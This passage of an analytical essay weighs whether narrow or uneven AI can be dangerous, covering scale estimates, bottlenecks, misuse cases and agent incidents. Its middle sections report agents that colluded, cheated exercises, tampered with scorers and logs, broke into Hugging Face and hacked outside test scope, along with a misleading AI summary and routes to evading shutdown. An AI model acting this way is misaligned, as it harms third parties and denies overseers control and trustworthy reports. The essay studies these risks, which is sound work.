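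But copies also share their weaknesses. Suppose any one reader has a 90% chance of missing a flaw in a plan. If 100 people read the plan independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is about 1 in 38,000. If the readers are 100 identical copies with the same blind spots, the chance stays close to 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, there are "basically 10 minds". Kokotajlo was worried about how much those few minds would get to decide. Copies with the same aims might find it easier to act together than a million strangers would, but they would be worse at noticing their own mistakes.

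### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could be dangerous because of their numbers. He imagined an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained it would already own enough hardware to run a great many copies.

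Karnofsky assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run a copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That is the same as 300 million copies for a year each, about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

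Karnofsky compares this to a planet full of skilled people trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the AIs would join forces against us and leaves their reasons for other essays, so the calculation covers only what they could do. He responds to the objection that people could unplug the servers by saying that the AIs could recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers in their own names. He admits that the details are speculative.

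Karnofsky's figure for training is still far above that of any known training run. The largest on record, according to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train the model Grok 4. By Karnofsky's formula, that much computation could run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of a large company and 2,000 times fewer than he estimated. But Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would grow 2,000-fold in a little under five years, and a run of the size Karnofsky imagined would happen around 2030.

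Karnofsky's figure for running a copy looks about right. At GPT-3's 350 billion operations per word, writing 50 words a second would take about 2 × 10^13 operations a second, and his figure is enough for a model nearly six times as large. Operation counts are only a rough guide, though, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

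### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumed that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The speed came from the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person reads a 500-word page in about two minutes and needs about 12 minutes to type one at 40 words a minute, so the models were about 60 times as fast at reading and 37 times as fast at writing. Many newer models reason at length before they answer. If a model writes ten pages of reasoning for every page it hands over, it is only about three times as fast as the typist. (A careful human writer would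 also need time to think, so the real ratio depends a lot on the task.)

Amodei used the same picture to explain the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagined 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing somewhere in the world and asked how a national security adviser should view them. He wrote that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people, but he assumed that these geniuses would take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

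Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, tested whether AI could realistically supply a country's worth of labour. They projected how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of the fast memory those chips need, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, that means roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night.

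| Estimate | Hardware | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | What one developer used for training | About 300 million for a year |
| The same formula with Grok 4's training run | What one developer used for training | About 160,000 for a year |
| Amodei, for about 2027 | A supposition, for the sake of argument | 50 million |
| Li and Bye, for chips made by the end of 2027 | All new AI chips in the world | About 33 million to 167 million |

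So Amodei's number is realistic for all the world's hardware combined, though no single company is likely to have all of it. Most of the chips will also be in use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. To run 50 million copies of itself, an AI would have to take hardware from paying customers, who would probably notice.

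The word "geniuses" is harder to justify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index of AI capabilities. An hour of an agent's time is therefore not yet worth an hour of a good employee's time on such work, and having more agent hours doesn't change that.

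Falling prices will increase the number of AIs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the decline that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the score.

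If prices fall 13-fold a year, an AI that costs $100 an hour to run today would cost about $8 next year and 60 cents the year after. After two years, the same budget could run 169 times as many copies of that AI, but other people would have better ones by then. Falling prices therefore help an AI trying to outwit the rest of the world less than they help someone whose plan needs only a fixed level of skill, such as running a million scams. Roodman and Bye also found that the price decline slows, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to under fivefold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work.

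### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That makes

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

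or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Agent-hours measure how long the agents ran, and converting them to human labour can easily give a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A direct conversion of the 880,000 agent-hours gives 440 years of work by one mathematician. But agents that start from the same model tend to have the same ideas. If ten of them, on average, pursued each line of attack without knowing about the others, the useful work would be only 44 years. If there were no such duplication and each agent worked ten times as fast as a mathematician, it would be 4,400 years. If the agents were both that duplicative and that fast, it would be 440 years again.

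The agents may also have started with a method that people devised. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the method did come from people, the agent-hours don't include some of the hardest thinking.

The case also doesn't show that having many agents is enough to turn ordinary reasoning into extraordinary results, because each agent may already have been better at this kind of mathematics than most mathematicians. A fair test would be to give ten copies of the same model the same problem and see how far they got in a year.

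The case does show how much work can fit into four days. Nobody could hire 10,000 mathematicians for a little over two weeks of full-time work, let alone get them to cooperate. Checking on so many agents is also difficult. If every agent wrote one page an hour, a person reading at two minutes a page would need almost 15 working years to read it all. People would have to rely on samples or on other AI systems to spot an agent that was doing something it shouldn't. Speed and numbers can therefore weaken human control even if no agent is cleverer than its supervisor.

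### When the rest of the world is slow

Mathematics suits fast minds unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything outside. Most projects also involve waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or people to reply. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how such delays limit the benefit of faster processing. If a share p of a project goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

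1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 for thinking and 10 for growing cells. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in less than a week, but the cells still need ten, so the project goes about nine times faster.

| Share of the project that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
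| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even an infinitely fast mind can only finish the project twice as fast. This may be why Amodei's geniuses think hundreds of times faster than we do but take only ten actions for each of ours. If they thought 200 times faster than humans but were only ten times faster overall, a little under a tenth of their work would be impossible to speed up.

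In his 2017 essay, Chollet took the idea of a bottleneck much further, arguing that people's circumstances, rather than their brains, limit what they achieve. He also pointed out that science has not sped up in proportion to its enormous growth in people and resources. This is a good reason to doubt that a million AI scientists would make a million times as many discoveries as one. It is weaker evidence against the benefits of speed, since adding more scientists does not test what would happen if each could think for a century between experiments. An AI also does not always have to wait long for results. AlphaZero mastered chess without any help from the outside world, and an AI looking for security holes can test its ideas on a copy of the software within seconds.

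In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world slowly, over decades, because people have to try out new systems in real conditions before they can rely on them. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of testing on public roads, which more thinking about traffic could not have replaced. In medicine, Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days, but Amodei says approval took nine months, so an AI that designed vaccines a hundred times faster would have saved only days.

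Amodei accepts most of this. He thinks AI could speed up progress in biology tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years' worth into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical about fitting a century into one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He expects even a tenfold gain because, in his view, a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and many of them could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right, a lack of ideas often held biology back, and speed and numbers would help with that.

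The share of a project spent waiting can also change, though Amdahl's formula treats it as fixed. Suppose experiments take up half of a project's time. If better planning halves the number of experiments needed, and the thinking goes 100 times faster, the whole project goes almost four times as fast, compared with about twice as fast with faster thinking alone. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research will have advanced less than digital work by the end of the decade, but also that there will be strong incentives to overcome the bottlenecks.

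These delays slow down useful products more than they protect us against harm. Much of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor describe goes into making sure that a car or a drug is safe, and someone who wanted to hurt people would skip those checks. They would still have to wait for bacteria to grow or for a factory to make parts, which gives other people a chance to notice. Breaking into computers or trading on financial markets involves much less waiting. Persuasion is in between. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its listener still has to wait for answers, so it couldn't win someone over in a second, but copies of it could talk to a million people at the same time.

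### Which gaps can speed and numbers fill?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, questioned the value of speed in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Presumably it would not, though Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired it first.

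His example shows that speed can't supply an ability that is missing altogether. It is a weaker argument against what a fast human-level mind could do, because people build on earlier thinking, which is how they got from spears to aircraft without better brains. But a mind has to keep what it learns to do this. An AI that forgot everything at the end of each task would be more like the dog, because it would start from the same point each time, however fast it ran. Written notes help, as long as the AI can tell which of its conclusions are worth writing down.

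How much repetition helps depends on whether the AI ever succeeds and whether it can recognise success. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, its chance of having solved the problem at least once is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%. Five hundred copies could get there in the time of one attempt. If the AI has no chance at all because it lacks some necessary idea, 500 attempts are worth no more than one. And if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, it ends up with 500 answers and no way to choose among them, so its chance of picking a correct one may still be about 1%.

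An AI with a poor record at finding security holes could become dangerous just by trying more often, because a break-in either works or doesn't. An AI that is bad at judging whom to trust would gain much less from more attempts, since it might not discover a mistake for months, and a failed attempt could alert the police. Extra speed also doesn't help when the necessary information is missing. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them. Thinking faster wouldn't help a household robot break fewer glasses if it can't feel how tightly it is holding them.

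## What narrow and uneven AI systems have already done

AI systems with obvious gaps in their abilities have already helped hackers attack companies, proposed possible chemical weapons, and broken into computers that nobody asked them to enter. In some of these cases, a person chose the goal and did whatever the AI could not. In others, people gave AI agents a limited task, usually a test, and the agents went beyond it. A person can do harm with a very narrow tool, but an agent that exceeds its task has to do much more of the work itself.

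### People who supply what the AI lacks

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the debate about AGI distracts people from dangers that are probably closer. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology, because the expert already has a goal and knows how to pursue it. The article compares narrow AI to a toddler with a gun, who "can still be deadly," but in cases of misuse the AI is closer to the weapon, and a capable person is using it. Because AI abilities are so uneven, the article predicts that the first dangers to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

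AI can cause harm without a malicious user. Transformer gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered people and may have played a significant part in several suicides, though it is very hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one death. Nobody wanted that outcome, and the model needed no skill beyond conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one especially flattering update within days, but the model's general tendency to agree with people was harder to remove.

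The best-known demonstration of misuse dates from 2021. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues worked for a company that used AI to look for new medicines, and before a conference on arms control they tried using it to look for poisons instead. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and thousands of similar molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls the result a wake-up call.

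Nobody was harmed. The researchers meant the exercise as a warning, so they made none of the molecules and withheld the operational details when they published their account in 2022. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such software and how many candidates it can produce, but did not show that any of the new molecules is toxic. Some might be harmless or impossible to make. The software could not make or test a molecule and had no aims of its own, so a real attacker would have had to do all the work after the software produced the list.

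### Designing viruses and checking orders for DNA

Newer models design proteins and whole genomes. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how their predictions replace some laboratory trial and error, and warns that a model that helps design a treatment for a virus could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. One of its examples is work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University built about 300 AI-designed bacteriophage genomes, and 16 of them produced working viruses.

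That is an impressive result, since a genome with one serious mistake usually doesn't work. But about 95% of the designs failed, and the model couldn't predict which ones would work. People chose the virus to imitate, selected the most promising designs, built them and tested them. The viruses were harmless to humans because the researchers had picked a harmless family. They had also excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that similar methods might one day work for small viruses that could cause a pandemic.

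Someone with a dangerous design usually still has to order the DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known toxins and viruses. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software no longer recognised many of them. The team told the companies before publishing, and an updated version of the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody had made the redesigned toxins, so the researchers could only predict which ones would have been dangerous.

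The episode is fairly encouraging, because the people who found the weakness repaired most of it before anyone was known to have exploited it. It also shows that an attacker who relies on a narrow AI has to get past defences that the AI can't help with, such as a company asking who is buying and why. But these defences are incomplete, because not every company checks its orders.

AI developers have their own safeguards with the same limitation. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters did not cover a large set of conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Contractors are less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, but Anthropic had not intended to rely on that.

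### Hackers with AI assistants

Computer crime gives better evidence about misuse, because real attackers have used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

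If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could attack roughly five to ten times as many organisations as before. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret, so the hackers had to check it. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A group running its own copy of a model would not have faced the risk of a provider detecting it and cutting off its access.

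An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had replaced the default passwords on its equipment. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that controls the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators that AI was not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack on industrial systems, but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry".

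A precaution that takes a few minutes defeated this attack, which supports Bostrom's point that an AI's power to hack depends on other people's defences. Gaudette also said that many small and medium-sized American utilities still lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly, so the same AI might succeed elsewhere without any improvement.

All of these cases support Transformer's main argument that a narrow or unreliable AI can make a harmful plan cheaper or faster if a person does the rest. They are weaker evidence that such an AI could cause a catastrophe, because none killed large numbers of people, and the steps people had to do themselves, such as making a weapon, may be the hardest.

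### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It ran about 10,000 of them on a set of exercises that each involved finding a hidden piece of data. Some of the agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models.

OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity.

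People at OpenAI gave the agents their original goal of solving the exercises, but the agents worked out for themselves that cheating would help. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every exercise, and they could have used it and stopped. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that obviously cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. When investigators read the agents' reasoning, the most common motive they found for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

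The incident was worse because the agents didn't understand the scoring. If they had, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. A capable agent with a false belief can do a great deal of damage pursuing something it doesn't need, although people often find an AI's mistakes reassuring because they make its plans more likely to fail.

The agents also tried to alter records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded in changing the main ones. Most of these efforts seemed to target the scorer, and few seemed meant to deceive people. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, but they didn't all behave alike. One decided not to take part, reasoning, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it".

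OpenAI then shut down the main model and barred even its own researchers from using it. Liu reported that a legal group sued the company in September, accusing it of breaking California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state of California also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

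The full extent of the incident is less clear. The investigation mainly covered the week of 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded how good OpenAI's safeguards were and how much of anyone's systems the agents had compromised. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been exchanging messages this way since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's computers continued after 13 July.

### Claude's excursions onto the internet

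Anthropic's models have also gone beyond their tasks. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

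Four other incidents happened by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, when it was collecting records to share with METR.

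The models in these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products, as is normal when testing what a model can do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's Claude would do the same. But they show that a model can be skilled enough to break into a real system and still fail to recognise that the system is real, or recognise it and carry on anyway.

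### Does loss of control depend on AGI?

Transformer's article concedes that some risks do rely on AGI, such as loss of control. The agents in July were not AGI by the strictest definitions, yet they escaped the limits OpenAI had set, worked together in large numbers and attacked another company. This seems at first to disprove the claim that loss of control relies on AGI.

Loss of control means that an AI acts against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. The July incident is clear evidence that a partly general AI can act against people's wishes, but it provides much less evidence that people would be unable to stop one, since OpenAI was able to shut the model down. To prevent the shutdown, the model would have had to copy itself somewhere safe, find money or computers, and keep running while people looked for it, which takes more of the abilities that a takeover would need.

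People had some difficulty understanding what had happened, and it is hard to correct a problem you don't understand. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a version of which had played a small part in the attack, because there were too many records for the investigators to read themselves. In the online discussion, one reader noted that the analysis had used about $400,000 worth of AI output. One of the AI's summaries, which the investigators called substantially misleading, did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

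Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects this problem to grow quickly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that if companies automate AI research, they will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face, and will depend on AI to explain what those agents are doing. He gave this about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. If he is right, people might gradually lose control even if no single agent is better than a person at everything.

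Transformer's concession also contrasts narrow AI with a system that can do almost everything humans can, which leaves out the large middle ground where the July agents belong. They could read a research paper, write software, plan over several days and persuade one another to help. It seems safe to say that AlphaFold will never escape human control. Whether an AI as broad as those agents could escape permanently is a much harder question, and the incident makes it less reasonable to be confident that it couldn't.

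### LeCun's reading of the incidents

LeCun, by contrast, told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and considered them "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes (the closed environments that should have contained them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

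This view has a lot of merit. A mistake in the setup caused Anthropic's four accidents, and careful engineers could have prevented it. OpenAI's exercises also made cheating likely. According to a reader in the discussion of the investigation, it estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents are likely to cheat when they are ordered to hack a program and have no legitimate way to do it. None of this requires a desire for power, which LeCun has always said AI lacks.

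The leaky sandbox doesn't explain the British test, however. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and the model did things in nine runs that it did not do in the other 34. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic isn't neutral, but a company protecting its models' reputation would have had good reason to blame the setup alone.

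The claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is also misleading. OpenAI asked them to solve exercises, not to tamper with records or attack another company. If LeCun means that they pursued the goal literally and ignored what the people who set it would have wanted, he is describing the behaviour that worries his critics. Carlsmith's argument, for example, doesn't require an AI to have a desire to dominate anyone.

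A preventable incident can still be harmful. The companies involved employ many of the world's best AI engineers and had strong reasons to avoid being sued or embarrassed, yet these incidents still happened. LeCun says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of computer security. That makes his view of these incidents more convincing, but it is a poor reason to be unconcerned about future ones.

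### What a list of incidents leaves out

These agents broke into computers to get a better score or a hidden piece of data. None of them tried to gain lasting control of anything, and there is no sign that they had plans for afterwards. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could hold on to power against determined opposition, and we can't infer from their behaviour how often an AI would try.

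The reported incidents are not a random sample, either. In the British test, the model misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work, it found the four accidents it already knew about and no others as serious, or about one per 120 million records. Neither figure is the chance that an AI will misbehave in ordinary use, because the first comes from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off and the second includes an enormous number of records in which the model had no way to reach the internet.

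Hacking tests probably make agents look more dangerous than they are in office work, because being told to break into one computer makes breaking into another seem more natural. But other incidents never reach the public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to record them systematically. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many may never become public.

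The known cases include only agents that people caught. An agent good enough to hide what it had done would not appear in anyone's records, so clumsy concealment in the known cases is weak evidence that every agent is clumsy. This is no evidence that better-hidden agents exist.

### METR's review and the remaining gaps

Companies also try to estimate the danger before incidents happen. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of mid-July. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that models have aims or behaviour that people did not intend. In February Anthropic had rated the same risk as very low, The Next Web reported.

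Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training methods. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

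Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk low, arguing that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go wrong. METR also rated the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

An example with invented odds shows why. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. Another has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being badly misaligned, but a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is the same for both:

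0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. Now suppose that developers make both models so capable that a misaligned one would certainly succeed. The risk from the better-behaved model rises tenfold, to 1 in 2,000. The risk from the other rises a thousandfold, to 1 in 20. If METR is right, today's models are more like the second of these, and their remaining gaps do much of the work of keeping people safe.

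METR had described some of those gaps in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research problem it judged poorly which results to aim for and which information mattered (METR, 2026). METR thought the model probably could not carry out advanced research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own. These weaknesses would hinder an AI trying to take over, but they also make AI less useful for ordinary work, so every AI company has a strong commercial reason to remove them.

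The gaps that make AI systems safe may already be shrinking, because an AI that helps to improve its successors can help to close them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much better access to the company's data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

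The gaps are also getting harder to measure. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

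## Whether keeping AI narrow would keep it safe

If today's AI systems are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, people could choose not to add some of them. Several writers have proposed this, but some would limit what an AI knows, others what work it takes on, and others how freely it acts. An AI can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others.

### Proposals to limit AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine is extremely competent but neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot that waits for questions covers many subjects but does little on its own. Aguirre would allow powerful AI of these kinds, which he calls "Tool AI", but would stop developers from combining all three properties at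 or above the level of the best humans.

To enforce this, governments would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks inspectors could check compliance through them. Developers who combined the three properties anyway would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

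A cap on computation would limit generality only crudely, because it would restrict a huge protein model as much as a general agent that used the same amount of computation. Developers also keep getting more ability out of the same computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. The liability rule targets generality more directly, but courts would need to decide how general a system is, and the existing tests can give very different results.

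In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, the novelist Karl von Wendt proposes shifting development towards specialised AI until someone can prove that general AI is safe. He points out that cars can't fly and aeroplanes can't do the shopping, yet our collection of specialised machines would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. He expects specialised AI to bring cures for most diseases in the same way. AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it can't form the idea that it should avoid being switched off. This argument is strong for AlphaFold but weaker for an AI that specialises in law or computer security, because that work requires knowing a good deal about people and computers.

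One reader of von Wendt's essay compared general AI to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue but are especially prone to becoming cancers. An adult body has over 30 trillion cells, and only about 200,000 of them are stem cells.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a system of many AI services, each with a limited task, which could together do anything a general AI could. One of the services would be developing new services. In a talk of the same name (EA Global, 2018), he said that the word "comprehensive" in his scheme "does the work of the G in AGI". Drexler limits each service's task but not its knowledge. A superb translator, for example, has to know about cooking, contract law and football, but its job ends when it has translated the page.

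In a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He took some comfort from how easily people can give such a model a narrow role. But he also called the news "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate one who wants to conquer the world.

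### How close one ability is to another

Whether any of these limits would hold depends on how much more an AI would have to learn to do what its developers wanted to prevent.

Suppose a company wants software that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Nearly everything the software has to learn, such as staying in lane and stopping for pedestrians, works just as well in a red car. The company could add a check that stops the software from starting red cars, but anyone who removed the check would have software that drives them well. At the other extreme, a short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no amount of work on those rules would produce a program that can drive. Go also turned out not to require general AI, though some people had expected it to.

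Most of the cases that matter for safety are somewhere in between. Finding a security hole to repair it and finding one to break in are nearly as similar as driving a blue car and driving a red one. Designing a bridge and deceiving the bridge inspector seem much less alike, so an AI might be very good at engineering but bad at deception. People disagree most about planning. With today's language models, a short program can turn an AI that only writes plans for humans into one that acts, by passing each step of the plan to a computer, so limiting an AI to writing plans may be less safe than it sounds.

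Studies of people suggest that skill at one task may not carry over to a similar one. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes studies in which expert radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients. In a 1980 experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending the parts along different roads. When nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, everyone who was told that the story was a hint solved the problem.

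As with the four-card puzzle, these results don't show what people could have learned. The ability to learn also matters for AI, because a system that lacks a dangerous skill but learns quickly may soon acquire it.

### Do specialists work better?

Limits on breadth would be much easier to defend if specialised AI also performed better. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it does, though their case is about performance, not safety. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. They doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry would match a specialist at either task.

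AlphaFold is their best example. In a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins, its second version got a median score of about 92 out of 100. A score of 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. The task did not require it to hold a conversation or plan a holiday.

AlphaGo's successors, however, became more general without getting worse at Go. AlphaGo learned partly from games between people and AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, but both were built for Go. AlphaZero then used one method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat AlphaGo Zero at Go. In 2019, MuZero did about as well at these games without being given the rules, and also learned 57 Atari games. General language models have since overtaken some specialised systems in mathematics and medicine.

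| Task | More specialised system | Broader system |
|---|---|---|
| Go, playing each other | AlphaGo Zero won 39% of games | AlphaZero won 61% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think scored 35 (2025) |
| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (2023) | Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% | GPT-4 scored 90.2% |

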